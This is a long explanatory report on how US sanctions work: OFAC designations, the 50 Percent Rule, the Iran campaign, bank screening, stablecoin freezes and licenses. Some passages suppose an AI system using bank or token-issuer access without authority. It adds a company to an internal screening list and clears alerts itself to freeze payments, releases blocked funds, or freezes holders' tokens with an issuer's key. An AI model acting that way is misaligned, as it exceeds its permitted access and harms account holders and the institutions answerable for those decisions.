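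It is hard to tell how common defensive filing is. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) reports that about 80 percent of SARs on cannabis businesses flag nothing suspicious. Those SARs are not evidence of defensive filing, because federal guidance calls for them on the grounds that cannabis is illegal under federal law. FinCEN's figures link the subjects of five FBI programs to about 20,000 SARs in fiscal 2025, less than half a percent of the year's total. That share understates the value of SARs, since other agencies use them and a report may become useful years later. Tax investigators found at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing on the main subject in 88.6 percent of the cases they opened, but only 11.7 percent of their investigations began with such a filing. The reports seem to help more often with existing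 cases than with finding new ones.

Shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, cause a different problem because the records may be accurate but name the wrong owner. In one of the best-known examples, the government sought in 2008 to seize Assa Corporation's stake in 650 Fifth Avenue, a Manhattan office tower. It said Assa was a front for Iran's Bank Melli. The case ended only in March 2026, with a settlement that will pay about $318 million to victims of Iranian-sponsored terrorism.

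The building helped inspire the Corporate Transparency Act, passed in 2021, which for the first time required many companies to give FinCEN the names of their *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control them. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies and American owners, arguing that the rule burdened small businesses, so now only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States have to report. A year before the exemption, the Treasury had itself described the lack of timely ownership information as an obstacle to investigations.

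The exemption does not affect the Turkish importer, because the act would not have covered it unless it registered in an American state. The exemption would matter if the Iranian businessman used a Delaware company to buy an office in New York. Banks must still ask corporate customers to identify anyone who owns 25 percent or more, but they can generally accept the answer unless they have reason to doubt it.

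Officials can also confuse two people with the same name. In January 2021 OFAC listed Alessandro Bazzoni, a trader it accused of helping Venezuela evade oil sanctions, along with companies it thought were his. One was a restaurant business in Verona owned by a different Alessandro Bazzoni. OFAC removed the business from the list about ten weeks later. A date of birth or passport number usually distinguishes such people, but payment messages often contain neither, so an operator with only those messages to check would probably make this mistake more often.

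## Putting a name on the sanctions list

A bank's duty to stop a company's payments normally begins with a designation, the decision that places a person, company, bank or vessel on OFAC's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (the SDN List). Evidence that the company works for a sanctioned person does not usually create that duty. After a designation, American banks must *block*, or freeze, the target's property, and US persons may not deal with the target unless OFAC permits it.

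OFAC does this work with only a few hundred staff. The list had well over 15,000 entries by 2025, including drug traffickers, arms dealers, banks and oil tankers.

### From evidence file to publication

Suppose OFAC has already listed the Iranian businessman under Executive Order 13902, which Trump signed in January 2020. OFAC now wants to list the Turkish palm oil importer that he secretly controls. The process usually works like this:

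1. An OFAC investigator chooses a criterion from the order. Order 13902 covers, among others, companies that operate in certain sectors of Iran's economy and companies that someone listed under the order owns or controls. The importer fits the criterion of control.
2. The investigator writes a memorandum that makes the case and attaches a source for each factual claim. Here the main exhibits would be the power of attorney and the loan agreement from the Istanbul bank. Other files rely on company registers, news reports or intelligence.
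3. Treasury lawyers check that the evidence meets the criterion. Justice Department lawyers, who would have to defend the decision in court, usually read the file too.
4. OFAC consults other agencies. The State Department might want to wait until after a summit with Turkey, and prosecutors might fear that a listing would alert their suspects.
5. OFAC's director or another senior official signs the designation.
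6. OFAC publishes the importer's name online and in data files that banks load into their screening software. The prohibition applies at once, and a notice in the Federal Register follows.

A file can take months to prepare, but the government can move much faster. Holland & Knight's *US Economic Sanctions* (2026) describes an order on Cuba that Trump signed on 1 May 2026. The State Department announced the first designations six days later. One target was Moa Nickel, a joint venture between a Canadian company and the Cuban state. The department listed it for operating in Cuba's metals and mining sector.

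The Cuba order also shows how broad the criteria can be. It covers people who support a listed party, act for it, sit on its board or own it, and the adult relatives of people listed under the order. Holland & Knight explains that the clause on relatives is meant to stop people hiding money with their families. Broad criteria also reduce what officials have to prove. To list a company for operating in a sector, they need to show only that it operates there, not that it did anything harmful.

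The published entry is short. OFAC's *Iran-related Designations* (2026), dated 23 November, includes a Hong Kong company called Grandez Trading Limited. Its entry gives a street address, a founding date, two registration numbers, a tag for the executive order and a warning to foreigners who might deal with it, but doesn't explain what the company did. The registration numbers help a bank avoid the kind of mistake OFAC made when it confused two men named Alessandro Bazzoni.

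### Secret evidence and court review

OFAC generally needs only "reason to believe" that the importer meets a criterion for designation, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. OFAC does not warn the importer or hear its side first. The reason usually given in executive orders is that a warning would let the target empty its accounts. The importer can respond only afterwards, by asking OFAC to reconsider or by suing.

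A lawsuit normally relies on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs most challenges to federal agencies. The judge asks whether OFAC followed the law, gave a rational explanation and had substantial evidence, but does not decide afresh whether the importer worked for the businessman. Substantial evidence can be less than is needed to show that a claim is more likely true than false. The evidence can include news reports and hearsay. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted both in 2003, when it upheld the listing of the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity accused of funding Hamas.

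IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the importer and its lawyers might never learn the strongest evidence against it. In 2011 a federal appeals court in San Francisco put some limits on this practice in a case about the Oregon branch of Al Haramain, a Saudi charity. The court ruled that OFAC had violated the branch's right to due process because it had not explained its reasons in time and had not tried to reduce the unfairness of secret evidence, for example by providing an unclassified summary. The court upheld the listing anyway because it thought these errors had not affected the result.

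The importer would probably get less protection than the Oregon branch did. American courts have generally held that foreigners without substantial connections to the United States cannot claim a constitutional right to due process. The importer could still argue that OFAC lacked evidence or misread the law.

European judges have been more demanding. In 2013 the EU's highest court ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the EU had listed as a supporter of terrorism. The court insisted on checking whether the allegations against him had a factual basis, and found that the EU had not substantiated any of them. An American court had upheld OFAC's listing of Kadi a year earlier, but the two courts did not have the same evidence, so the comparison is imperfect.

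Defenders of the American approach argue that a listing is a reversible foreign policy measure rather than a punishment, and that disclosing the evidence could expose informants. Critics reply that a company can lose its bank accounts around the world over evidence it has never seen. The foreign policy argument seems strong when applied to whether to put pressure on Iran at all, but it is weaker when applied to whether a particular company sent a particular payment, since judges regularly decide questions of that kind.

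Targets seem more likely to succeed when they challenge OFAC's reading of the law, as users of the crypto service Tornado Cash successfully did in 2024.

### The 50 Percent Rule

A sanctioned businessman can set up new companies faster than OFAC can list them. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule partly addresses this. If blocked persons together own 50 percent or more of a company, directly or indirectly, the company is blocked too, even if it is not on the SDN List.

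Take a trading company with two blocked owners, one with 30 percent and the other with 25 percent. Neither has a majority, but their combined stake is 55 percent, so the company is blocked. The rule then passes down to its subsidiaries:

| Company | Who owns it | Stake that counts | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading company | Two blocked people (30% and 25%), others (45%) | 55% | Yes |
| Shipping company | Trading company (60%), others (40%) | 60% | Yes |
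| Warehouse company | Shipping company (50%), others (50%) | 50% | Yes |

Once the trading company is blocked, OFAC counts its whole 60 percent stake in the shipping company. OFAC does not multiply the stakes along the chain, which would give the two blocked people's economic share of the warehouse company, 16.5 percent (0.55 × 0.60 × 0.50).

The same method can leave a company unblocked when a blocked person has a much larger share. Suppose a blocked person owns 49 percent of each of two holding companies, which together own all of a third company. The blocked person's economic share of the third company is 49 percent, but their stake in each holding company is below the threshold, so none of the three companies is blocked.

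Until August 2014, OFAC did not add together the stakes of different blocked owners, so the trading company would have escaped blocking. Today, the owner with 25 percent could still try to avoid the rule by selling 6 points to a friend, which would bring the total down to 49 percent. OFAC has warned companies about such sales. Holland & Knight lists warning signs that include a transfer around the time of a designation and the involvement of a sanctioned person's relatives.

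The rule depends on ownership, and control alone does not trigger it. The Turkish importer's only registered shareholder is a 24-year-old who is not on the list, so, going by the importer's records, the rule would not block it. OFAC could argue that the shareholding is a sham and that the businessman is the true owner. Designating the importer would be much simpler, because Order 13902 covers control as well as ownership.

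Banks have to apply the rule themselves, since OFAC does not publish a complete list of the companies the rule covers. Many banks buy ownership data from commercial firms. The arithmetic is easy for a computer, and an AI system with access to company registers could trace stakes through millions of firms. However, it would get the wrong answer for the importer unless it found the power of attorney or the loan agreement and understood what it implied.

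### Four ways to apply pressure

Officials can block a target, restrict a foreign bank's American accounts, declare a whole sector to be at risk, or threaten *secondary sanctions*, which penalize foreigners for dealings that may have no connection to the United States.

| Measure | Immediate effect | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full blocking | US persons freeze the target's property and stop dealing with it | It is the strongest measure, and banks can apply it by name | It can hurt innocent depositors and trading partners |
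| Limits on correspondent accounts | US banks close or restrict a foreign bank's accounts | It cuts off dollars without freezing the bank's assets | It has little effect on a bank that can do without dollars |
| Sector determination | Anyone operating in the sector becomes eligible for blocking | One document can deter thousands of companies | It blocks nobody by itself, and its limits may be unclear |
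| Secondary sanctions | Foreigners risk blocking or the loss of US accounts | They can discourage trade that never passes through New York | They anger allies, and the threat has to be believable |

These measures overlap, because the threat in a secondary sanction is usually blocking or an account restriction. Which of the two is imposed can matter a lot. In 2012 the United States barred the Bank of Kunlun, a Chinese bank that dealt with Iran, from dollar accounts but did not put it on the SDN List. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favors strong pressure on Iran, still considers the bank a key channel for evading sanctions. FDD's *Operation Economic Outcast's Success Depends on Aggressive, Sustained Enforcement* (2026) suggests listing the bank, arguing that this would push its majority owner, the state-run China National Petroleum Corporation, to stop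 supporting it. The oil company has much more business abroad to protect than the bank does.

Account limits may still be the better choice for a large bank with ordinary customers, because they stop the bank's dollar payments without trapping those customers' money in the United States.

Secondary sanctions rely on the hub differently. The United States cannot directly stop a Turkish bank from converting Iranian oil revenue into gold in Istanbul, but it can make the bank choose between that business and its dollar accounts. Most banks earn far more from dollars than from Iran. When Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, many large European companies gave up their Iranian business, even though an EU law forbade them to comply with the American sanctions.

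On 24 August 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign that has used all four measures against Iran. The United States and Iran had reached a fragile peace agreement in June that promised sanctions relief, and a temporary license for Iranian oil sales was due to expire three days before the announcement. The White House's *Operation Economic Outcast* describes the aim as cutting every remaining economic lifeline. Bessent warned that any entity laundering money for Iran would lose access to the dollar system.

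According to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026), the first day's measures included nearly 60 new designations and sector determinations for digital assets, technology, gold, aviation and shipping. OFAC also suspended several licenses. American officials gave foreign governments deadlines to end their business with Iran.

### Golden Global Bank

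Eleven days later, on 4 September, OFAC designated Golden Global Investment Bank of Istanbul and two of its subsidiaries. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye* claims that the bank's founders set it up to help Iran move oil revenue from China to Turkey, where money exchangers could turn it into cash and gold. It also accuses the bank of facilitating transactions worth tens of millions of dollars for the Qods Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and of knowingly offering correspondent banking services to Iranian institutions.

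OFAC relied on two criteria in Order 13902. One was that the bank operated in the financial sector of the Iranian economy, even though it was in Istanbul. The other was that it had knowingly taken part in a significant transaction connected with that sector since 10 January 2020, the date of the order. OFAC designated the subsidiaries because of their links to the bank. If the bank owned at least half of each, the 50 Percent Rule would have blocked them anyway, but listing them gave other banks names to search for.

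Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye revokes Golden Global's banking license* reports that the bank denied the allegations the same day. The bank said the people and companies the Treasury had named were not its clients and that it had not dealt with them even indirectly. It promised to pursue legal remedies. The Treasury's announcement does not give dates or amounts for individual transactions, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A court could see the full file, but it would probably defer to OFAC if the file contained some solid evidence.

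The bank did not survive long enough to benefit from a lawsuit:

- **16 September:** Turkey's banking regulator let the state deposit insurance fund exercise the rights attached to 99.98 percent of the bank's shares, except the right to dividends.
- **4 November:** The regulator decided to revoke the bank's license, under a provision for banks that cannot pay their debts on time.
- **6 November:** The decision appeared in Turkey's Official Gazette.

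The legal ground for the revocation was the bank's finances, so the revocation does not confirm the American allegations. A bank can fail after losing its correspondent banks and its customers' confidence, whether or not it helped Iran.

The bank's shareholdings also show why it matters whom OFAC lists. Samanyolu Haber's *İran Bağlantısı Suçlaması Sonrası BDDK Devrede* (2026) gives the three main stakes as 53.98, 32 and 14 percent. The 50 Percent Rule does not extend to a blocked company's owners, so the bank's designation did not block its shareholders. If OFAC had listed only the largest shareholder, the bank would have been blocked automatically. Listing only the other two, who held 46 percent between them, would not have been enough to block it.

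An AI system with access to the bank's New York correspondents could also have held its dollar payments on 4 September. But Turkish regulators would probably have treated the problem as a technical fault or a cyberattack and helped the bank recover its money, rather than taking over the bank. The designation had a different effect because everyone who dealt with Golden Global had to expect the cutoff to last, and knew that helping the bank could bring sanctions on them too.

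### Has the campaign worked?

At first the campaign did much less than Bessent's language suggested. JNS's *Treasury launches 'Operation Economic Outcast' against Iran* notes that the Treasury held off on imposing secondary sanctions on Iran's trade partners. *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, reports only limited new sanctions a week after the launch and describes the campaign up to then as mainly an effort to threaten Iran's partners into leaving.

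The Associated Press' *U.S. sanctions Turkish bank, accusing it of helping Iran transfer oil revenue* (2026) was harsher. It reported on 5 September that the effort to force countries to cut ties with Iran had so far failed. It said threats that might have applied to China and India had quickly turned into warnings and negotiations. It also cited Banque Misr UAE, an Egyptian bank's branches in the Emirates, whose operations Washington had moved to limit without imposing sanctions.

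Bessent argued that countries needed time to move away from Iran because sudden penalties could upset the global financial system. This argument is serious, since blocking a major Chinese bank would also hurt American importers, lenders and investors who deal with it. But foreign governments understand this too, so the threat is least believable against the partners that matter most to Iran.

Despite this reluctance, OFAC listed a major Chinese refinery in April 2026, before the campaign began. The refinery bought Iranian crude directly, and Holland & Knight described its designation as the first of its kind and a significant escalation.

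Supporters of the campaign agree that threats alone will not be enough. In their FDD brief, Sayeh and Meizlish argue that rigorous enforcement could meaningfully reduce Iran's evasion of sanctions. They consider Dubai and Hong Kong the most important places to act, but think closing Iranian bank branches there would be only a first step because front companies handle so much of the money.

The administration has expanded its sanctions campaign against Iran since early September. On 23 November it listed more than two dozen exchange houses, front companies and key personnel, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks*. *US Treasury says its moves to isolate Iran's economy are working* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the campaign had targeted 185 entities, 66 individuals and 31 vessels by 2 December, in the Emirates, Turkey, China,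 Hong Kong and elsewhere. These brought the number of Iran-related targets since February 2025 to about 1,700.

Newsroom America's *Treasury Marks 100 Days of 'Operation Economic Outcast'* (2026) summarizes the results the Treasury claims for the operation. Iran has loaded no oil onto ships since 25 August, the day after the launch. The rial has lost more than 60 percent of its value in less than a year, falling to about 3 million per dollar. Turkey revoked the license of Iran's Bank Mellat in September, and Lebanon revoked Bank Saderat's in October. The UAE restricted Bank Melli's local branches, and several countries barred Iranian airlines.

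It is hard to know how much of this the sanctions caused. The United States had been blockading Iranian ports since April, and a blockade can stop oil exports without any help from banks. The rial had already passed 2 million per dollar in late August, and annual inflation was 66 percent in July, according to FDD. The rial lost about a third of its value after the campaign began, falling from 2 million to 3 million per dollar, but war and lost oil income would have weakened it anyway.

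The actions of foreign governments are better evidence that the pressure worked, because a naval blockade would not explain the closure of a bank branch in Beirut. But some governments had their own reasons to turn against Iran. The Emirates, for example, had moved to cut direct trade and financial ties a few days before Bessent's announcement.

The Associated Press's verdict therefore looks premature as a judgment on the whole campaign, since it came less than two weeks after the launch. Its point about major trading partners has held up better. The banks in the Treasury's 100-day account are mostly foreign branches and subsidiaries of Iranian banks, along with Golden Global, and the account mentions no large Chinese or Indian bank.

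Iran's Foreign Ministry calls the measures a "crime against humanity" that endangers the health and livelihoods of millions of civilians, and says other countries have a legal duty not to apply them. Food prices had risen by more than 130 percent even before the campaign took effect. Bessent says the pressure will continue until Iran accepts that it can never have a nuclear weapon. A Treasury official told Shalal on 2 December that more measures were coming, without giving details.

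## How banks stop a listed party's payments

OFAC's prohibition applies as soon as the agency publishes a name, but banks can't stop the party's payments until they find that name among their customers and payments. Banks call this search *sanctions screening*. Software does most of it, and employees decide the doubtful cases.

Suppose OFAC has now listed the Turkish palm oil importer, which then tries to send another $5 million to Jakarta.

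1. Bank A downloads OFAC's new data file and loads it into its screening software.
2. The software compares the new entry with Bank A's own customers. It finds nothing, because Bank A's customer is the Istanbul bank, not the importer.
3. When the payment message arrives from Istanbul, the software compares the names and addresses in it with the list.
4. The importer's name matches, so the software holds the payment and raises an alert.
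5. An employee compares the details and either clears the alert or passes it to a specialist.
6. Bank A releases, rejects or blocks the payment.

A delay at the first step gives the importer time to move its money. In 2025 Finland's financial regulator examined screening at 17 banks and payment companies, which must apply EU and UN lists. Eight reported updating their lists within 24 hours, according to FIN-FSA (2026). The regulator considered a 24-hour delay risky because a target is most likely to move funds immediately after the announcement.

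### How the software compares names

Exact comparison would miss misspellings and abbreviations, so banks use *fuzzy matching*, which scores how similar two names are. One common method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one name into the other. It then divides that count by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1 to get the score, which is usually written on a scale from 0 to 100.

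The table applies this method to Grandez Trading Limited, the Hong Kong company that OFAC listed in November. The variants are invented.

| Name in the payment message | Listed company? | Changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandez Trading Limited | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| Grandes Trading Limited | Yes, misspelled | 1 | 96 |
| Grandview Trading Limited | No | 3 | 88 |
| Grandez Trading Ltd | Yes, abbreviated | 4 | 83 |

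A bank that investigates every score above 85 would stop the innocent Grandview and miss the abbreviated Grandez. Lowering the threshold to 80 would catch Grandez but still raise a false alarm on Grandview.

Software can solve this particular problem by changing "Ltd" to "Limited" before it compares the names. Such fixes are less reliable for names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi, the most common original languages on OFAC's lists, according to Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* The two Federal Reserve researchers tested several fuzzy methods on deliberately difficult names and addresses. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms but made the methods miss many more true matches. (Language models did much better, with 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method.)

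### Most alerts are false

In September 2026, OFAC revised its advice on handling alerts. The bank employee reviewing an alert should first check which list produced it, since screening tools often include lists from other agencies and the bank's own internal list. If it was an OFAC list, the employee should compare the full entry with everything the bank knows about the customer or payment. A different date of birth or registration number suggests that the person or company is not the listed one. A matching address proves little by itself, because many companies can register at the same address.

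If the message contains too little information, Bank A can ask the Istanbul bank for documents. If several details match and nothing rules the match out, the employee checks whether an exemption or license covers the payment. Bank A has to make the final decision itself. OFAC used to advise banks to call its hotline when they found several similarities, but it now states that it does not confirm matches.

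Incomplete list entries can make it harder for banks to identify a listed party's payments. The law firm Willkie (2026) reported in July that OFAC had removed 84 entries, including some for targets that were listed more than 20 years earlier with too little identifying information for effective screening.

An illustrative calculation shows why false alarms take up so much of the work. Suppose a bank screens a million payments, of which ten involve a listed party. The software catches all ten but also wrongly flags half a percent of the others:

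- **False alarms:** 999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000
- **Real hits:** 10
- **Total alerts:** about 5,010

One alert in 501 is real, so 99.8 percent are false even though the software correctly cleared 99.5 percent of the innocent payments. At five minutes per alert, the bank would need about 418 hours of staff time to find the ten real hits. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would still leave about 100 false alarms for each real hit.

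Real matches may be even rarer than this. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large American banks in 2018. The median rate of true OFAC matches in their screening of wires and accounts was 0.00004 percent, and some banks found no true customer matches. If the figure is a share of everything screened, as seems likely, it means two true matches in every five million items, compared with 50 in the example. The institute represents large banks, which have an interest in showing that compliance is burdensome. But EU lawmakers reached a similar conclusion about payment screening in Europe. They wrote in the preamble to their law on instant payments, which Hogan Lovells quotes, that the "large majority" of flagged transactions turn out not to involve anyone under sanctions.

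The EU responded by requiring providers of instant payments to check their own customers at least once a day, and immediately after any new listing. Checking customers produces fewer false alarms because a bank knows their birth dates and passport numbers. The method works if the banks at both ends of a payment apply the same list. Bank A can't rely on it, because the Istanbul bank is not generally subject to American law and might keep a customer that OFAC has listed.

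### Blocking and rejecting

A bank freezes an illegal payment if a blocked person has an interest in it. OFAC defines an interest very broadly, to include indirect, future and contingent ones. If no blocked person has an interest, the bank *rejects* the payment, meaning it refuses the payment and returns the money.

| Payment reaching Bank A | What Bank A does | Where the money goes |
|---|---|---|
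| The listed importer pays for palm oil | Blocks it | A frozen account at Bank A |
| An unlisted Turkish company pays an unlisted Dubai trader for Iranian carpets | Rejects it | Back to the Istanbul bank |
| An unlisted company with a name like the importer's pays for palm oil | Releases it | On to Bank B |

To block a payment, a bank must execute the payment order and put the funds into a blocked account, rather than just hold the message, according to the federal bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Office of Foreign Assets Control*. Bank A therefore debits $5 million from the Istanbul bank's account but doesn't pay Bank B. The importer loses the use of the money, and the producer in Jakarta doesn't get paid, although it may have done nothing wrong.

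An account holding frozen payments must pay interest at a commercially reasonable rate, and only OFAC can authorize withdrawals. A bank may pool frozen payments in one account if it can still identify each payment and its interest, according to OFAC's *How does a financial institution block an account or a funds transfer?* (2002, updated October 2026).

Bank A must report a blocked or rejected payment within 10 business days and attach documents such as the payment instructions and invoices. OFAC's *Reminder to File the 2026 Annual Report of Blocked Property* (2026) explains that the bank must also file a yearly report by 30 September on all blocked property it held on 30 June. These reports probably help OFAC find new targets as well as track frozen money, since the documents show who was trying to do business with whom.

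If Bank A freezes the wrong company's money because of a similar name, it can release the money without a license and only has to file a report with OFAC. But it risks a penalty if a blocked person does have an interest in the money, so a cautious bank can ask OFAC to approve the release first. The company cannot use that procedure and has to persuade the bank.

An AI system with access to Bank A's software could imitate the first part of this process by adding a company to the bank's internal list. The software would then hold its payments as if OFAC had listed the company. But an employee who checked the alert would find no OFAC entry and would probably release the money. If the AI also controlled which alerts were cleared, the freeze might last until the Istanbul bank complained and Bank A could not name a legal basis for it.

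### Why private firms do the work

American sanctions impose *strict liability*, so OFAC can penalize a firm that dealt with a listed party without intending to or knowing it, as the law firm Mintz (2026) explains. But IEEPA protects a bank that wrongly freezes a payment in good faith. It is therefore safest for a bank to stop a doubtful payment, even if that annoys a customer.

Most foreign banks have no general duty to follow OFAC's list, but many screen against it anyway. If the Istanbul bank sends the importer's payment to New York, it may have to explain to its customer why the money is frozen. If it keeps sending such payments, Bank A might close the Istanbul bank's account. The US government can also threaten foreign banks directly. In May 2026, Treasury officials warned that banks supporting Iranian trade could face secondary sanctions.

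This arrangement saves the government a lot of work. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey spent about $173 million on US sanctions compliance and employed more than 915 people to do it, probably several times as many as OFAC had working on sanctions.

It also leads to *overcompliance*, in which firms refuse business that the law allows. In 2019 Mölnlycke, a Swedish maker of wound dressings, told an Iranian patients' group that it would not do business involving Iran, even under exceptions to the American sanctions. When OFAC temporarily licensed Iranian oil sales in June 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight expected many financial institutions to avoid the transactions anyway. Some of that caution was reasonable, because the license did not protect them from terrorism laws or from lawsuits by victims of attacks.

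### What gets through

Many screening systems miss names with small spelling changes. The Finnish regulator gave the firms' software two sets of entries, one copied exactly from the sanctions lists and one with small changes, such as a missing letter or a different birth date. Four firms' systems performed poorly even on the exact copies. On the altered entries, only seven firms got good results when screening customers, and only five when screening payments. Firms that had outsourced system maintenance did worse on both sets. The sample is small, and large New York banks may have better software, but the test suggests that a sanctioned company could sometimes get a payment through with a slight misspelling.

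Ownership is harder to catch because the message may not name the listed person. Suppose the importer pays freight charges to a Dubai shipping company, and neither is on the list, but the sanctioned Iranian businessman owns 60 percent of the shipping company. Under the 50 Percent Rule the payment is blocked property, but Bank A sees only two unlisted names and sends it on.

OFAC (2015) accepts that this will happen. It would not pursue Bank A if the bank was only an intermediary, had no direct relationship with the shipping company, and neither knew nor had reason to know who owned the company. This protection does not apply if Bank A already has the ownership information in its files. Banks must also check the ownership of their direct customers. The policy seems fair to intermediaries, which could not investigate every company named in every payment. But it also allows some legally frozen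 money to keep moving and gives a bank more responsibility when it learns more.

IMG Academy, a Florida boarding school, enrolled the children of two listed parents and received payments for them for years. OFAC (2026) counted six illegal enrollment agreements and 83 illegal transactions. A full year at the school cost each family about $100,000. Some of the money came from credit cards the parents had put on file. Unlisted people and companies, mostly in Mexico, sent most of the rest by wire to the school's account at an American bank.

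The children weren't on the list either, so a wire naming only the payer, the school and a student would not have matched any entry. Venable's *What Independent Schools Need to Know About OFAC Sanctions Laws* (2026) concludes that the parents presumably used other people to avoid detection by banks.

The school had much better information than the bank. The parents gave it their full names, which matched their entries on the SDN List, and it invoiced them by name. But it never checked the names against the list. OFAC's rules apply to schools as well as banks, and a few minutes with OFAC's free search tool would probably have found the match. By the time the school reported the payments, OFAC was already investigating. The school settled for $1.72 million in February 2026.

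### Freezing stablecoins

A *stablecoin* is a cryptocurrency token designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar. The company that issues it promises to redeem tokens for dollars and holds reserves to back that promise. People can send tokens to each other without a bank, so the transfer doesn't pass through Bank A's screening software.

The issuers of the largest stablecoins can also stop these transfers by blacklisting addresses. A program on the blockchain records how many tokens each address holds, and the issuer has a digital key that lets it add an address to the program's blacklist. The program then blocks transfers out of that address, so the holder keeps the tokens but cannot spend them. Some issuers can destroy the frozen tokens and create replacements elsewhere.

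A bank can freeze only the money that reaches it, whereas a stablecoin issuer can freeze its tokens wherever the holder lives and whichever exchange they use. This works even when the US has no jurisdiction over the issuer. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, is based in El Salvador but freezes tokens at the request of American authorities.

The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025, turns this technical ability into a legal requirement. American issuers already had to block listed people's property. The act also requires approved issuers to:

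- follow the Bank Secrecy Act, including its rules on identifying customers and reporting suspicious activity
- run a sanctions compliance program
- have the technical means to block, freeze and reject illegal transactions
- obey lawful orders to freeze or destroy tokens

American platforms may offer a foreign issuer's tokens only if the issuer is able and willing to obey such orders. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027. FinCEN proposed detailed rules on money laundering and sanctions early in 2026, but in August Holland & Knight described the regulations under the act as just starting to take shape.

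In May 2026 the Treasury said its campaign had already helped to freeze almost $500 million in crypto that it tied to Iran's government, according to Kurdistan24's *US Sanctions More than 50 Iranian Companies, Vessels, and individuals*. The report doesn't break this down by currency or by who froze the money. FinCEN estimates that Iranian crypto activity has reached billions of dollars a year, which suggests that much more was still moving. OFAC has since listed BitBank, a digital asset exchange that it links to the sanctioned Iranian financier Babak Zanjani, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Digital Asset Exchange Enabling the Iranian Regime*.

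Speed matters even more with stablecoins than with bank payments, because a target who expects a freeze can exchange them for bitcoin within minutes, and bitcoin has no issuer that can blacklist an address. Investigators also have to connect an address to its owner before the stablecoin issuer knows what to freeze.

An AI system that controlled a token issuer's key could freeze any holder's tokens in seconds, without any bank's cooperation. This is probably the closest anyone could come in the dollar economy to cutting off a person's payments without legal authority. But the freeze would cover only that company's token, and the issuer could reverse it after regaining control of the key.

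## Licenses, wind-downs and removal from the list

A bank that holds a listed party's money needs a *license* to release it, even if the payment looks harmless. A license is OFAC's permission to do something that sanctions would otherwise forbid. OFAC publishes *general licenses*, which anyone who meets the terms can use without applying. It also grants *specific licenses*, each of which lets one applicant carry out one set of transactions.

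### How licensing works

Some general licenses are permanent parts of OFAC's regulations, such as those that let American lawyers work for a listed company or let a bank deduct its normal fees from a blocked account. OFAC issues others in response to events, and these usually expire.

Many of the temporary ones are *wind-down licenses*, which give people time to end their business with a newly listed party. *October 21, 2026*, by the compliance blogger Mr. Sanctions (2026), lists two from a single day. One let ships that OFAC had just blocked unload their cargo. A wind-down protects people who signed contracts when the business was legal, but it could also give the target time to collect its debts, so OFAC often requires that any payment to a blocked person go into a blocked account.

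A specific license takes longer. Suppose Bank A has frozen the Turkish importer's $5 million, and the producer in Jakarta has already shipped the palm oil.

1. The producer applies through OFAC's website, names everyone involved and attaches the contract and shipping papers. The importer or one of the banks could apply instead.
2. OFAC checks whether a general license or an exemption already covers the payment.
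3. OFAC considers who would benefit from the payment and how it has treated similar cases. It often asks the State Department about foreign policy.
4. If OFAC agrees, it issues a license that names the parties and the payment.
5. The producer shows the license to Bank A, which then pays.

The producer's case for a license is weaker than it looks, because paying for the palm oil would also settle the importer's debt. The sanctioned businessman behind the importer would then benefit from money that OFAC wanted to keep from him. OFAC might still grant the license if the producer would otherwise go bankrupt. It could set a deadline or require reports, and it could revoke the license later.

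OFAC has no general deadline for deciding license applications. A 2000 law requires the Treasury to report how long it takes to approve exports of food and medicine to certain countries, but there seems to be no similar regular report for other licenses. Simple applications can take weeks, while politically sensitive ones can take many months.

A license also protects the people who rely on it. OFAC can penalize violations up to ten years old, so Bank A may have to prove years later that it was allowed to pay. An AI system that controlled Bank A's software could release the $5 million in seconds, but it could not give the bank that proof. Bank A would have moved blocked property illegally, and Bank B might stop the payment again when it screened the importer's name.

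### Lukoil

On 22 October 2025 OFAC listed Lukoil, one of Russia's two biggest oil companies. Under the 50 Percent Rule, the listing also blocked its majority-owned foreign subsidiaries. These included about 2,000 filling stations in Europe, Central Asia, the Middle East and the Americas, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *U.S. okays transactions with Lukoil gas stations outside Russia through late April* (2025). An American driver who bought fuel at a Lukoil station would have broken the law.

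OFAC prevented this with OFAC's *General License No. 128* (2025), issued the same day. It has replaced the license four times:

| License | Issued | Valid until | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22 October 2025 | 21 November 2025 | Stations can operate, but money for other blocked parties goes into blocked accounts |
| 128A | November 2025 | 13 December 2025 | Extends the deadline |
| 128B | 4 December 2025 | 29 April 2026 | Lukoil's foreign companies can use their blocked accounts for station business |
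| 128C | 14 April 2026 | 29 October 2026 | Extends the deadline, and bars transfers to Russia |
| 128D | 15 October 2026 | April 2027 | Extends the deadline |

According to OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the license for Lukoil's stations was meant to limit the effect on retail customers. OFAC's *General License No. 128C* (2026) bans transfers to Russia, so the stations can pay their staff and suppliers but can't send profits to Moscow. A separate license covers Lukoil's companies in Bulgaria, including the refinery at Burgas. OFAC renewed the two licenses together (*Iran-related Designations; Cuba Designation; Issuance of New and Amended General Licenses*, 2026), and both now run until April 2027 (Lester, *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027*, 2026).

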